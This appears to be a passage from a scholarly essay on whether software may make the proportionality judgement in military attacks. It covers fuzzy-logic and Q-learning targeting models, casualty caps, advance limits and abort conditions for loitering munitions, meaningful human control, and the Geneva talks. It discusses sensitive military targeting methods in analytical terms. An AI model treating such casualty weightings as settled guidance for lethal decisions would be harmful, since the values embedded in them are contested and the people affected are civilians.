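The United States has defended a more modest version of the position. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (United States, 2019), a working paper for a UN expert group in Geneva, starts from the premise that the law imposes duties on people and on the parties to a conflict, not on machines. It then considers what a commander has to judge in three situations.

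A missile can use its own sensors to home in on a target the operator has already chosen. The United States saw no new legal question in this, provided the sensors make the missile more accurate.

A machine may also assess whether something is a target and leave the decision to a person. Whether that person may rely on the assessment depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what the other evidence suggests, and how urgent the decision is. Acting on the assessment would seem reasonable in combat if the machine rarely makes that mistake and intelligence reports support its conclusion. The person should look for more information before striking if the machine often makes that mistake, the context contradicts its assessment, and there is no hurry.

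Finally, a commander may switch on a system that will attack targets nobody has yet seen, such as a defence that shoots down incoming rockets. The commander then applies the proportionality rule to switching it on. Accurate sensors, warnings to civilian aircraft and rounds that destroy themselves if they miss reduce the risk to civilians.

The United States also suggested that where an autonomous system would discriminate better than a minefield or an artillery barrage, using it might count as a precaution the attacker *should* take. A commander could then have to answer for deciding not to automate. But the United States gave software a smaller role than Arkin did. In its examples, software finds targets and improves accuracy, while a person still weighs harm against advantage. Rockets in flight and tanks in a mountain pass are also fairly easy cases, because few civilians are likely to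 be near them.

### Models that make the comparison

Some researchers have tried to program the weighing itself. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2020) presents a model for cyber operations that draws on interviews with 40 military commanders from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The first of its three layers estimates what a cyber weapon would do to the target and to other systems, the second sorts those effects into military advantage and collateral damage, and the third labels the operation proportional or disproportional.

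The model uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the third layer, a collateral damage score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as both "low" and "medium", each to a degree of 0.25, so the rules for both categories apply and the program blends their results. A typical rule labels an operation disproportional if the advantage is low and the collateral damage is high.

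Four military-technical experts tried the model on two invented cases. In one, malware would send a terrorist drone carrying explosives off course over a city to stop it from reaching a president. The model and three of the four experts judged this disproportional. In the other, an operation would shut down a port's fuel pump to stop a ship carrying chemical weapons from leaving, which the model and all four experts judged proportional. Maathuis and colleagues report accuracies of 75 and 100 per cent, but these figures measure agreement with the four experts, since neither case has a known right answer. The experts also supplied the estimates that went into the model. The test therefore suggests that the model's rules resemble the way these experts reason, but it provides little evidence about whether software could produce the estimates. One commander whom the researchers interviewed described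 judging military advantage as "the feeling of knowing the opponent". The model only gives advice, and three of the experts rated it useful while one was neutral.

In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, Maathuis trained a program by trial and error to label situations proportional or disproportional. Each situation has four features: civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage, each rated low, medium or high, and whether civilian objects are damaged. These features give 54 possible situations. The program gained ten points when its label matched a rule written by experts and lost ten when it did not. After training, it matched the experts' rules in all 54 situations, of which 34 were proportional and 20 disproportional.

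A perfect score was to be expected, because Maathuis tested the program on the same short table it had learned from. It does show that a machine can reproduce answers without error once people have agreed on them. When Maathuis counted psychological harm as part of civilian injury, the split changed to 32 proportional and 22 disproportional. The choice about what counts as harm therefore changed the outcome before any program was trained.

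Other prototypes use different methods. *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* uses simulated agents, and Maathuis and Scharringa's *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* proposes combining a neural network with fuzzy logic.

### Fear, anger and misread instruments

These systems appeal largely because people have made grave mistakes when deciding under pressure. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew believed it was descending to attack them. The US investigators thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. In 1994 two American fighter pilots flew close past a pair of US Army helicopters over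 northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

Software doesn't panic, and it applies the same rule at the end of a night shift as at the start. Arkin and colleagues add that soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, but a robot has no life to protect, so it "can and should value civilian lives above their own continued existence". This seems to be the best part of the case, because it changes what is feasible. An army can order a machine to wait until someone shoots at it, but can hardly give a patrol that order. They admit that nothing guarantees designers will build robots this way. A commander with few expensive robots may also be reluctant to lose one.

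Human Rights Watch replied in 2012 that compassion also restrains killing, and that a dictator could send unfeeling robots against his own people without fearing a mutiny. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that emotions can restrain people, but cite Rwanda and the Balkans, where emotions led to atrocities.

Both shootdowns were failures to identify a target, so they are more direct evidence for using machines to verify targets than for using them to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Anger can also affect the software through the people who set its limits. Officers who choose a casualty cap in the week after a massacre may choose a high one, which the program will then apply to every strike.

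### What a log can show

An officer's reasons for approving a strike may never be written down, whereas Arkin's governor reports which constraint blocked an attack, with an explanation of that constraint in ordinary language. The United States argued similarly in 2019 that weapons could automatically record their own operation and flag unusual uses for review, much as banks flag suspicious payments, and that engineers could correct a fault through a software update. But every copy of the software will repeat a fault until someone notices it.

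How much people can learn from a log depends on the kind of program that produced it. Arkin and colleagues kept neural networks out of the governor's ethical components so that people could read and correct the rules. Adding a neural network, as Maathuis and Scharringa propose, makes the program somewhat harder to understand. Even a governor with readable rules may take its facts from an image classifier whose errors are hard to explain. Investigators can use a log to confirm that a strike stayed below a cap of 3, but they can't learn from it why the cap was 3 unless the people who chose the figure recorded their reasons.

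### Making the law's open terms more definite

Software cannot apply a word like "excessive" until somebody specifies what it means. Vestner, a lawyer at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that this will gradually make the law of targeting more definite. For instance, the law requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but sets no level of certainty at which doubt ends. An army that uses AI has to choose one, and Vestner offers 80 per cent as an illustration. The army might likewise decide that a precaution is not feasible if it has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and would cause a large military disadvantage.

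Vestner expects such figures to spread. Armed forces that fight together will share them, and officers will start to use them for decisions that involve no AI, because one set of definitions is simpler than two. Defined levels of statistical certainty would then partly replace the standard of the reasonable commander. This would improve accountability, because it is easier to check whether an officer respected a published threshold than whether the officer was reasonable.

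A definite rule can still be a bad one, or settle a dispute without debate. Vestner describes a 2022 model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that assigns numerical weights to civilian harm and military advantage. It counts the safety of the attacker's own forces as part of the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher reject that reading of the law and say that the safety of one's own forces belongs under precautions. A programmer has to pick one side, and officers who use the tool may never learn about the choice.

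States may also prefer to keep the law vague. Vestner acknowledges that they might reject common figures to preserve their freedom of action. They could classify the thresholds in their software, or deny them any weight as evidence of customary law, as the US Joint Chiefs of Staff do with their estimation method. Each army could then have its own precise rules while the law that binds them all stays as vague as it is now.

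## The case for keeping the judgement with a person

Many lawyers, philosophers and campaigners think that nobody can properly settle in advance what counts as "excessive", or that a person must make the proportionality judgement even if a machine could. The difference matters because better software may solve the problem if the objection is that software judges badly, but not if law or morality requires a person to decide.

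### Lives and military advantage have no common unit

Suppose two officers agree that bombing a certain bridge would kill four civilians and delay an enemy brigade by twelve hours, but one would approve the strike and the other would refuse. They disagree about how many lives a twelve-hour delay is worth, and no unit measures both. More intelligence would not settle this, because they already agree on the facts.

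The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, thought the proportionality rule was hard to apply because comparing civilian harm with military advantage is often a comparison "between unlike quantities and values". It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh the two alike. It also listed questions that an attacker has to answer before making the comparison, such as which harms to include, over what period and area to measure them, and how much danger the attacker's own forces must accept to protect civilians. On this view, "excessive" expresses a value judgement, and a machine's answer only reflects the values of whoever programmed it.

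Supporters of automation can reply that people compare unlike things every day, often with numbers. Courts award money for a lost leg, and commanders have worked with casualty cut-off values. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis* (2022), a paper from the T.M.C. Asser Institute in The Hague, presents a weighting model that compares incidental harm with military advantage. Some cases are also easy to judge without a common unit. The ICTY committee gave the example of a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, which an army clearly may not bomb.

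This is a good answer to anyone who says the comparison is impossible, but the compensation for a lost leg does not measure what the leg was worth. Judges or legislators chose the figure, and they can explain and revise it. Somebody likewise has to choose the weights in a model or the level of a casualty cap. If destroying the bridge counts for ten points, a program will allow the strike at two points per death and forbid it at three. Incommensurability therefore means that a person has to make the value judgement at some stage, but not necessarily for every attack.

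### Context that no list can cover

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol allowed commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and said that "common sense and good faith" should guide them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law likewise notes that the law provides no pre-defined table for calculating proportionality.

One reason to avoid a fixed list of factors is that almost anything can affect whether a strike is proportionate. A rumour of a ceasefire may bring families back to a street that has been empty for a month. An officer who hears the rumour can look again before approving a strike there. A program that relies on the list will do so only if somebody thought to include rumours.

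Dorsey uses the term "quantification fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that measurable inputs and outputs can capture the moral and legal complexity of war. People who make this mistake tend to ignore whatever they cannot easily count. The hamlet ratings of the Vietnam War, for example, looked precise but rested on subjective answers and manipulated data. In a proportionality assessment, deaths are easier to count than mental harm, displacement or lost livelihoods, so a numerical procedure may understate the harm without anyone intending it. Dorsey would rather train commanders on past cases by comparing the harm planners expected with the harm that occurred.

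This is a serious criticism of lookup tables like the one in Arkin's ethical governor. Large language models are harder to dismiss because they do not work from a fixed list and can respond to a report of a rumour that no programmer foresaw. In response, Dorsey cites studies which found that these models often miss subtle contextual meanings and do worse when engineers compress them to run more efficiently. She concludes that the models cannot replace human judgement.

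That was weak support for such a broad conclusion in 2025, and it is weaker now, because the failures of one generation of models are poor evidence about the next. The leading models of 2026 can read a long file of reports, point out that two conflict and explain what an ambiguous remark probably means. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces reportedly relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to help identify priority targets and select munitions in the 2026 campaign against Iran. This does not show that the system handled context well, but the general claim that language models cannot follow context is no longer a good reason to exclude them.

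Dorsey's point about compression is more convincing. A drone that has lost its data link can use only a model small enough to run on board, so an army cannot assume that this model will perform as well as the best models in a data centre.

It is also hard to test how well any model judges proportionality. Engineers can test whether a program recognises tanks because people agree on what a tank is. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on why proportionality is different. A system that learns which attacks are proportionate needs precisely labelled examples, and the law's terms are so open that such labels "almost cannot exist by design". A language model can learn from ordinary text without labelled strikes, but its testers would still need some agreed answers to mark it against. Human Rights Watch adds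 that armies are putting AI into use faster than anyone can test it, and that data from one war may be a bad guide to another. Armies have the same difficulty in showing that their officers judge well. The lack of labels is therefore a reason to distrust accuracy claims about both models and officers, but it does not prove that officers judge better.

### The law places the duty on people

Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The philosopher of technology Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that the rules on proportionality, on military necessity and on telling civilians from military targets implicitly require human judgement. He combines this requirement with the human rights to life and due process to conclude that people have a duty not to let an automated process start using lethal force unless a human has found that force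 morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". The ICRC also holds that the law requires "context-specific judgements" from the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that AI systems must leave those people able to make them.

Jensen, an American law professor, disagrees. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not reserving it for humans, so a machine could do the analysis if it did it well enough. He wants the law to demand the "best application possible", not the best "humanly possible". Paul Ney, the US Defense Department's general counsel, argued similarly in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not be "an end in itself". The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki thinks the law focuses on humans because of its history, and that states could abandon that focus.

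At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that the words "those who plan or decide" might burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to higher commands. A large majority nevertheless wanted a single provision that would also cover a junior officer in close combat. The delegates were arguing about which people the duty should bind, and seem to have assumed that it would bind people. That supports Asaro's view of what they had in mind, but it also means that they never considered and rejected letting a machine make the judgement.

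A more practical reply is that a person must decide, but that a person who relies on a tool is still deciding. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, describes an F-16 pilot attacking in bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb guides itself. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law, yet this is an ordinary attack by a human pilot. One can fairly ask why a commander who relies on a program should be in a different position.

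But the pilot relies on people who can make the proportionality judgement. If a program made the comparison and an officer merely approved its result, nobody in the chain would have made that judgement. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, two early writers on meaningful human control, argue that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not control in any substantive sense. Human Rights Watch says that a person needs training, information, time and suitable procedures to exercise judgement. It adds that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

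This seems the more natural reading of Article 57, since people can hardly weigh harm and advantage if they know little about either. An officer could still take the casualty forecast, the list of weapons and even a draft assessment from a program, if he or she understood them well enough to disagree. Asaro's demand for a fresh human determination in every case goes further than the treaty's text. Human Rights Watch also goes further, proposing as policy an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards.

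States disagree about how much human control is needed. In the talks that Jensen reviews, Greece and Germany held that the law requires some human control over the selection of targets, while the United Kingdom thought direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable.

### Killing without moral understanding

Some opponents would object even to a machine that followed the law perfectly. Human Rights Watch argues that only people can grasp what a human life is worth, and that autonomous weapons would treat their targets as data points. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called using unmanned systems to deliver force in policing an "affront to human dignity".

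Roughly, the argument is that whoever decides to take a life must recognise what they are taking. A machine is not alive, will never die and cannot recognise this, however fluently it writes about the value of life. On this view, the person it kills is therefore wronged, even if a human officer would have ordered the same attack and even if the machine kills fewer people overall. Kahn (2022) calls the view that no automated system may decide to kill "Prohibitionism", and grants that its premises are intuitive.

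Opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about how much to rely on the argument from human dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* gives dignity priority over other objections, such as arms races and failures that spread at machine speed. Sharkey (2018) thinks it wiser not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons compromise dignity too. For example, an artillery crew may never learn that anyone lived in the house its shell hit.

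Proportionality makes Sharkey's point harder to answer. The dignity argument applies most directly to people whom a machine selects as targets, but the proportionality rule protects bystanders, and even a careful commander usually knows them only as a number on a casualty worksheet. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim as an individual, most human proportionality decisions violate it too. Defenders of the argument could require only that whoever accepts the number understands that it stands for people and can refuse. An officer can meet that condition but, on this view, a machine cannot.

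The other difficulty is that a ban on automated judgement could lead to more deaths. Suppose an automated system would kill two bystanders in a battle in which conscientious officers would kill ten. The eight people it would spare could reasonably object to a ban that protected their dignity but led to their deaths.

*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who do the killing as well as their targets, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse, eroding moral restraint. This is partly a prediction about behaviour. If it is right, automation could lead armies to kill more people, so even someone who cares only about the number of deaths would have reason to worry.

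### Software that only gives advice

Taylor Woodcock, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, thinks that software can displace an officer's judgement even when it only gives advice and the officer makes the decision.

Woodcock's objection is strongest against software that recommends whether to treat an attack as proportionate. In the Asser Institute's (2023) summary, proportionality assessments are contextual, qualitative and value-laden, while data-driven software works from correlations. Such software estimates how closely a case resembles its training data, so an officer who adopts the result has not received a proportionality assessment, even if the result looks like a colleague's second opinion.

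A tool that supplies only information can also distort the judgement, though less obviously. Suppose a program reports how many civilians are in a village, which requires it to separate civilians from fighters. If its training data came from operations that treated armed men of a certain age as fighters, it may count armed farmers guarding their animals as fighters too. The commander then weighs the military advantage against a civilian count that leaves those farmers out. The commander may reason faultlessly from that count without ever considering the most important question, which is whether those men are civilians.

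Woodcock also points out that commanders learn what counts as reasonable from shared training, experience and past decisions. So software used in thousands of decisions could gradually change the standard reviewers use to judge those decisions. Vestner expects something similar and welcomes it, because he thinks definite thresholds are easier to check.

Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that the role of proportionality began to change before decision-support software arrived. They treat lawyers' commentaries on proportionality as an earlier, "analogue" form of decision support. Proportionality used to give commanders some discretion within particular rules, but in their account it has become a "master norm", a general habit of seeking compromises that reshapes other rules by stealth and helps to make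 new technologies lawful. AI fits this habit well because both depend on weighing losses against gains and both encourage people to turn the world into data. Decision support also becomes part of the judging itself, whereas earlier technologies, such as a more accurate missile, gave commanders new things to judge.

If Gunneflo and Noll are right, Woodcock overstates the difference between human and machine reasoning. A commander who already thinks in terms of expected casualties and cut-off values may find a program's advice persuasive because it has the same form as his or her own reasoning. Keeping a person in charge would then achieve less than its supporters hope, unless that person also learned to reason differently.

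Human advice has always shaped commanders' decisions too. A staff officer who briefs a general on three possible strikes has left out others, and the first casualty figure the general hears may keep influencing the general's judgement. But the general can ask why the officer chose those three. Software can also generate reasons, though it may be hard to tell whether those reasons produced the result. Experiments can show how far commanders defer to software better than legal argument can.

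### If the machine made no factual mistakes

If a program could always predict exactly who would die in an attack and what the attack would achieve, the argument from context would be much weaker, because that argument is mainly about what software overlooks.

Military advantage and civilian harm would remain incommensurable even if the program predicted both perfectly. The two officers at the bridge already agreed on the facts, so perfect predictions would not narrow their disagreement. The program might give the right verdict in clear cases, such as the refugee camp, but in close cases reasonable commanders can differ, and there may be no single right verdict.

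How states read Article 57 would determine whether the law still required a human to decide. Jensen would let the program do the analysis if it could also apply the rule. The ICRC's reading would still require a commander to make the judgement, though with far less to check beforehand. States could also amend the treaty, so the law protects human judgement only as long as they want it to.

The dignity argument would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on the program making errors. But it would be harder to act on, because refusing to use the program would mean accepting deaths that it could have prevented.

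Woodcock's concerns about bias and unreliable data would disappear, but the effect on commanders' habits could get worse. An officer whose software had never been wrong about the facts would have little reason to question its output. If it also recommended bombing the bridge, the officer might not notice that this recommendation, unlike the forecast of four deaths, depended on a choice about what those lives were worth.

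## The case for limits that commanders set in advance

As a middle position, a commander could make the proportionality judgement before launch and let a weapon act on it for a limited time. The commander decides that strikes on certain targets, in a certain place and during certain hours, would not cause excessive civilian harm. The weapon then searches and attacks without further approval, but only while the facts behind that decision hold. If they no longer hold, it must break off or get a new decision.

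The idea resembles the maximum harm, X, that Schmitt and Thurnher wanted commanders to set for attacks on a tank. X applies mainly to a type of target, whereas the middle position ties the judgement to one operation in a defined area and period, after which the permission expires.

The Swiss lawyer Marco Sassòli argues that every rule of IHL addresses humans, but that planners may be far from an attack in time and distance "as long as they define the parameters according to which the robot attacks". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) also quotes his condition that the planners make sure the robot has the information it needs to apply those parameters. For example, a weapon that cannot detect people cannot apply a commander's ban on strikes near civilians.

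### Six limits on one operation

Suppose a commander expects enemy rocket launchers to drive through a village along a two-kilometre stretch of road. At seven, just after dawn, drone footage shows the road is empty. The commander judges that destroying a launcher there would justify the damage to nearby walls and parked cars, and sends a loitering munition. This small aircraft carries a warhead and can circle for two and a half hours looking for a target, then dive onto it.

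| Limit | Setting | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Rocket launchers only | The weapon mistakes a lorry for a launcher |
| Area | The two kilometres of road | Civilians walk into the area |
| Duration | Until 8.15 | Civilians arrive earlier than usual |
| Number of engagements | One strike | The one strike hits a crowd |
| Expected civilian harm | No deaths or injuries | The sensors miss people indoors |
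| Abort conditions | People within 150 metres, or a lost data link | The weapon cannot sense the change, such as a ceasefire |

The cap on expected harm stops a strike that would exceed it, whereas a casualty cut-off value sends the strike to a higher authority for a decision. A weapon with a cap above zero would have to count the people nearby and predict how many it would hurt, while one with a cap of zero would only have to detect that someone is there.

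Advance limits suit some kinds of target better than others. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as radars and warships. A radar that directs air defences is a military objective whatever its crew is doing, but a farmhouse is one only while soldiers are using it. Under the restriction, a target's status is therefore not something that could change after launch. The expected harm to civilians still could, since the crew can park a mobile radar beside a school, so the restriction does not settle proportionality.

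The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, partly because of the danger to wounded, sick or surrendering combatants (ICRC, 2026). A soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon took off may be trying to surrender by the time it arrives.

### A market that opens at nine

Now suppose a market opens on the same road at nine every morning. If the commander had set no time limit, the weapon could keep searching until half past nine. At ten past nine, a launcher drives in among the stalls. The weapon identifies it correctly, inside the permitted area, and makes the one strike it is allowed. Unless it can detect the shoppers, it kills them without breaking any of its instructions.

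In that case, the commander made the mistake at seven. Anyone planning to keep a weapon over a village road all morning should ask when people use the road. A reviewer could conclude, without knowing anything about the weapon's software, that a reasonable commander would have found out about the market.

With an expiry time of 8.15, the weapon is gone before the traders set up. The commander can film the road again at eight and decide whether to allow another fifteen minutes. That decision would be a new proportionality judgement based on new facts.

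A timetable does not help if the market opens at half past seven because of a holiday nobody at headquarters knew about. Either the weapon must then detect the people itself, or somebody must see them and recall it. A commander who cannot recall the weapon cannot carry out the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, so a weapon without a recall link seems to need narrower limits from the start.

The military advantage of a strike can also shrink with time. If the launchers threaten a river crossing that friendly troops will finish at 8:00, destroying one at 8:15 gains less than destroying one at 7:30. The commander has to allow for that change when setting the expiry time or send the weapon a new instruction.

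### How long a judgement stays valid

No rule sets how long a proportionality judgement remains valid. In a 2021 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac treated three questions as open: how far in advance an attacker may make the legal assessments, how long these remain valid once an autonomous weapon is active, and whether anyone has to keep them up to date.

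Military manuals give some guidance on the related duty to verify targets. The British manual requires staff to review target lists constantly, giving the example of an enemy headquarters that ceases to be a military objective when the formation moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require the attacker to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if the person is on an approved list. Norway also requires soldiers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. Sari interprets the duty to verify as lasting until the engagement begins.

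How quickly a judgement goes out of date depends on the facts behind it. Houses stay where they are, so a judgement about damage to buildings may last for weeks. A judgement that a street is empty may last for minutes. An invented calculation shows what a commander accepts by choosing a longer search. If unexpected gatherings form along the road at random, once every ten hours on average, then:

chance that no gathering forms = e^(−hours of search ÷ 10)

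The chance falls from 95 per cent for a half-hour search to 88 per cent for an hour and a quarter and 78 per cent for the full two and a half hours. A longer search makes the weapon more likely to find a launcher, but also more likely to find one in a crowd. The commander cannot work out from the formula how long the search should last. The formula would also be badly wrong for the regular market, where the chance of a crowd jumps at nine instead of rising gradually through the morning.

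### Whether one judgement can cover every strike

When the commander launches the munition, nobody knows which launcher it will hit, if any. Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues that the commander therefore can't complete the proportionality assessment at launch. Expected harm and military advantage both depend on the target's function, location and surroundings. The proportionality rule also concerns attacks on a specific military objective, so in Sari's view it doesn't apply until a person or machine has chosen that objective.

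The ICRC regards an attack as beginning when the user activates the weapon. It requires the user to assess in advance every strike that could follow, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active, and to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Few people could do this for a weapon active across a province for two days, which is why the ICRC wants limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use. It also says that instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions".

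Jonathan Kwik, whose 2024 book covers the lawful use of autonomous weapons, attributes much of the dispute over their legality to the question of what counts as one attack. If every firing is a separate attack that needs its own human judgement beforehand, the law more or less rules these weapons out. If the attack starts at activation, one judgement might cover several firings. Minelaying is a rough comparison, since the person who lays a mine does not know who will set it off. But a mine stays in place, while a loitering munition searches for targets.

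Sari thinks anyone who reserves all legal assessments for humans must either accept that no weapon that chooses its own targets can ever be lawful or concede that machines may perform some of the assessments. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that such weapons are unlawful, but the ICRC and most states do not.

Sari seems to be right about verification. The commander has decided that launchers are lawful targets, but something still has to establish that the vehicle on the road is a launcher and not a lorry. Proportionality is different, because a commander can reasonably approve a strike without knowing its details if every strike the limits allow would be acceptable. To check this, the commander has to compare the *greatest* civilian harm the limits allow with the *smallest* military advantage they allow. For example, destroying a launcher loaded with rockets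 brings a greater advantage than destroying a broken-down one under tow. If the weapon can't tell them apart, the commander has to weigh the civilian harm against the advantage of destroying the one under tow.

Commanders who set limits in advance cannot rely on the average harm expected across the attacks they authorise. Suppose a commander authorises ten strikes on launchers. Nine would take place in open fields and harm nobody, while the tenth would kill five people at a market. The commander might find the average of half a death per strike acceptable for a launcher, but the market strike could still be excessive. A judgement about a class of attacks covers each attack only if the limits exclude cases like the market strike.

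Sari describes three ways to comply with the rule after activation:

- A person makes the assessment, using information that the weapon sends back. This slows the attack down.
- The weapon makes the assessment. Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI systems are not yet good enough at the contextual and value-based judgements this requires.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This demands less of the technology but severely limits the weapon's usefulness.

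The last of these is close to the middle position with a cap of zero. Sari points out that avoiding all damage to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to civilians. Almost any strike in a village would damage at least one wall. But walls do not move, so the commander can see them at seven and decide then how much damage to accept. The weapon needs a stricter abort condition mainly because of people, who can move after the commander has decided.

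Approving a weapon's limits in advance also does not excuse a commander who could have checked the target. Sari reads the duty to verify as requiring human operators to take part where that is feasible and where they would do better than the machine, other things being equal. A headquarters with a live view of the road and five minutes to spare could therefore not leave verification to the weapon just because someone had approved its limits earlier.

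### What the weapon can check

Two Israeli weapons show how much depends on the sensors. The Harpy flies to an area its operator chose and searches for radar signals, for up to two and a half hours according to one account Sari cites. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives onto a match. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy aborts.

That abort condition stops the attack if the target is not an active radar, but not if people are nearby, because people do not emit radar signals. If the weapon can detect nothing else, the commander can keep it away from a market only by choosing the right area and hours for it to operate. Those limits may be enough at sea or in a desert.

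The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a camera and recognises targets by features it has learned from examples. In normal use the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. According to Rafael, the manufacturer, users set their own rules on whether a bomb that can't find its assigned target may attack something else. The company has also described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. An air force could therefore change how much of the target selection is automatic without buying a different weapon.

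Learned features also identify a target less directly than a radar signal does. A system using a camera may identify a launcher by its outline and wheelbase, which a timber lorry might share. A commander who relies on a limit on target type also needs the target profile to stay as approved, because the limit has no fixed meaning if the weapon can adjust the profile during a mission.

Limits can also loosen over time. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armies have generally used autonomous weapons where civilians are absent or excluded, and often under human supervision, but that constraints on where the weapons are used and what they target are weakening. Israel's reported casualty allowances in Gaza were also set in advance, so advance limits are not necessarily strict.

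### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats have debated the commander's role mostly in terms of "meaningful human control." Article 36, a British group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. The UK government had said that humans would stay in control of weapons, and the group asked what that control would consist of. It called for meaningful human control over *individual* attacks, which would require the people responsible to have adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects, a person to start the attack, and somebody to be accountable for the result.

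The word "individual" is a problem for limits set in advance. In 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36 said that the law requires human judgement about an attack on "that specific military objective at that time". The commander on the village road made a judgement that covered launchers in general from 7.00 to 8.15. Whether that is specific enough depends again on where one attack ends and the next begins.

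In 2018 two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed an account of control that does not require a person to be present at the moment of the strike. It has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

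One way to test for tracking is to change a morally important fact and see whether the outcome changes. A Harpy with no other limits would dive onto a radar whether the radar was in an empty field or beside a full school playground, so it does not track the presence of children. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to people, machines and procedures together. A commander who knows the school's hours and sets the search times to avoid them can therefore make the whole operation respond to the presence of children, even though the weapon cannot detect them.

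Tracing can fail even when someone has signed the launch order. It fails if the commander believes the weapon can detect people when it can't. It also fails if only the engineers know about this limitation and nobody told them how the army would use the weapon.

This account partly supports the middle position, because an officer who has studied the road, the weapon and the market's hours may have more control over a strike an hour later than an operator who has two seconds to approve a target on a screen. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which moral reasons are relevant and how closely the system must follow them. A weapon that aborts for ten bystanders but not for one responds to a moral reason, but deciding whether it responds enough is itself a proportionality judgment.

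### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise that judgment. In August 2026 Sari still cited the version of 25 January 2023.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. It also distinguished judgement from control. An operator can control every part of a weapon but exercise little judgement if they fire by reflex whenever it recommends a strike. Roff and Moyes make a similar complaint about button-pressing.

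The directive does not require a person to approve each target, but senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. It also comes close to making the middle position policy, because it requires weapons to complete their engagements within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from an operator.

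The directive leaves the size of those constraints to commanders. A two-hour search over a village and a two-minute search over open water could both be "appropriate", and the word doesn't specify that the village needs a shorter time. "Meaningful" is just as vague. In practice, Article 36 starts from a person's judgement about each attack and asks for exceptions to be justified, while US policy requires less involvement wherever the situation seems to permit it.

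### The talks in Geneva

States have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts specific types of weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which ran from 2014 to 2016 and were followed by a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). By 2025 the group was working on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), so delegates could discuss possible rules before agreeing whether they would be binding.

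The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some delegations wanted to go further. In consultations before the March 2026 session, one delegation demanded a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The wording had changed by June 2026. As Sari describes that month's draft, upholding the law requires human judgement and control, but not constant direct control. The appropriate level depends on the operational context, the weapon's characteristics and other factors. The draft also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human" and states that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines".

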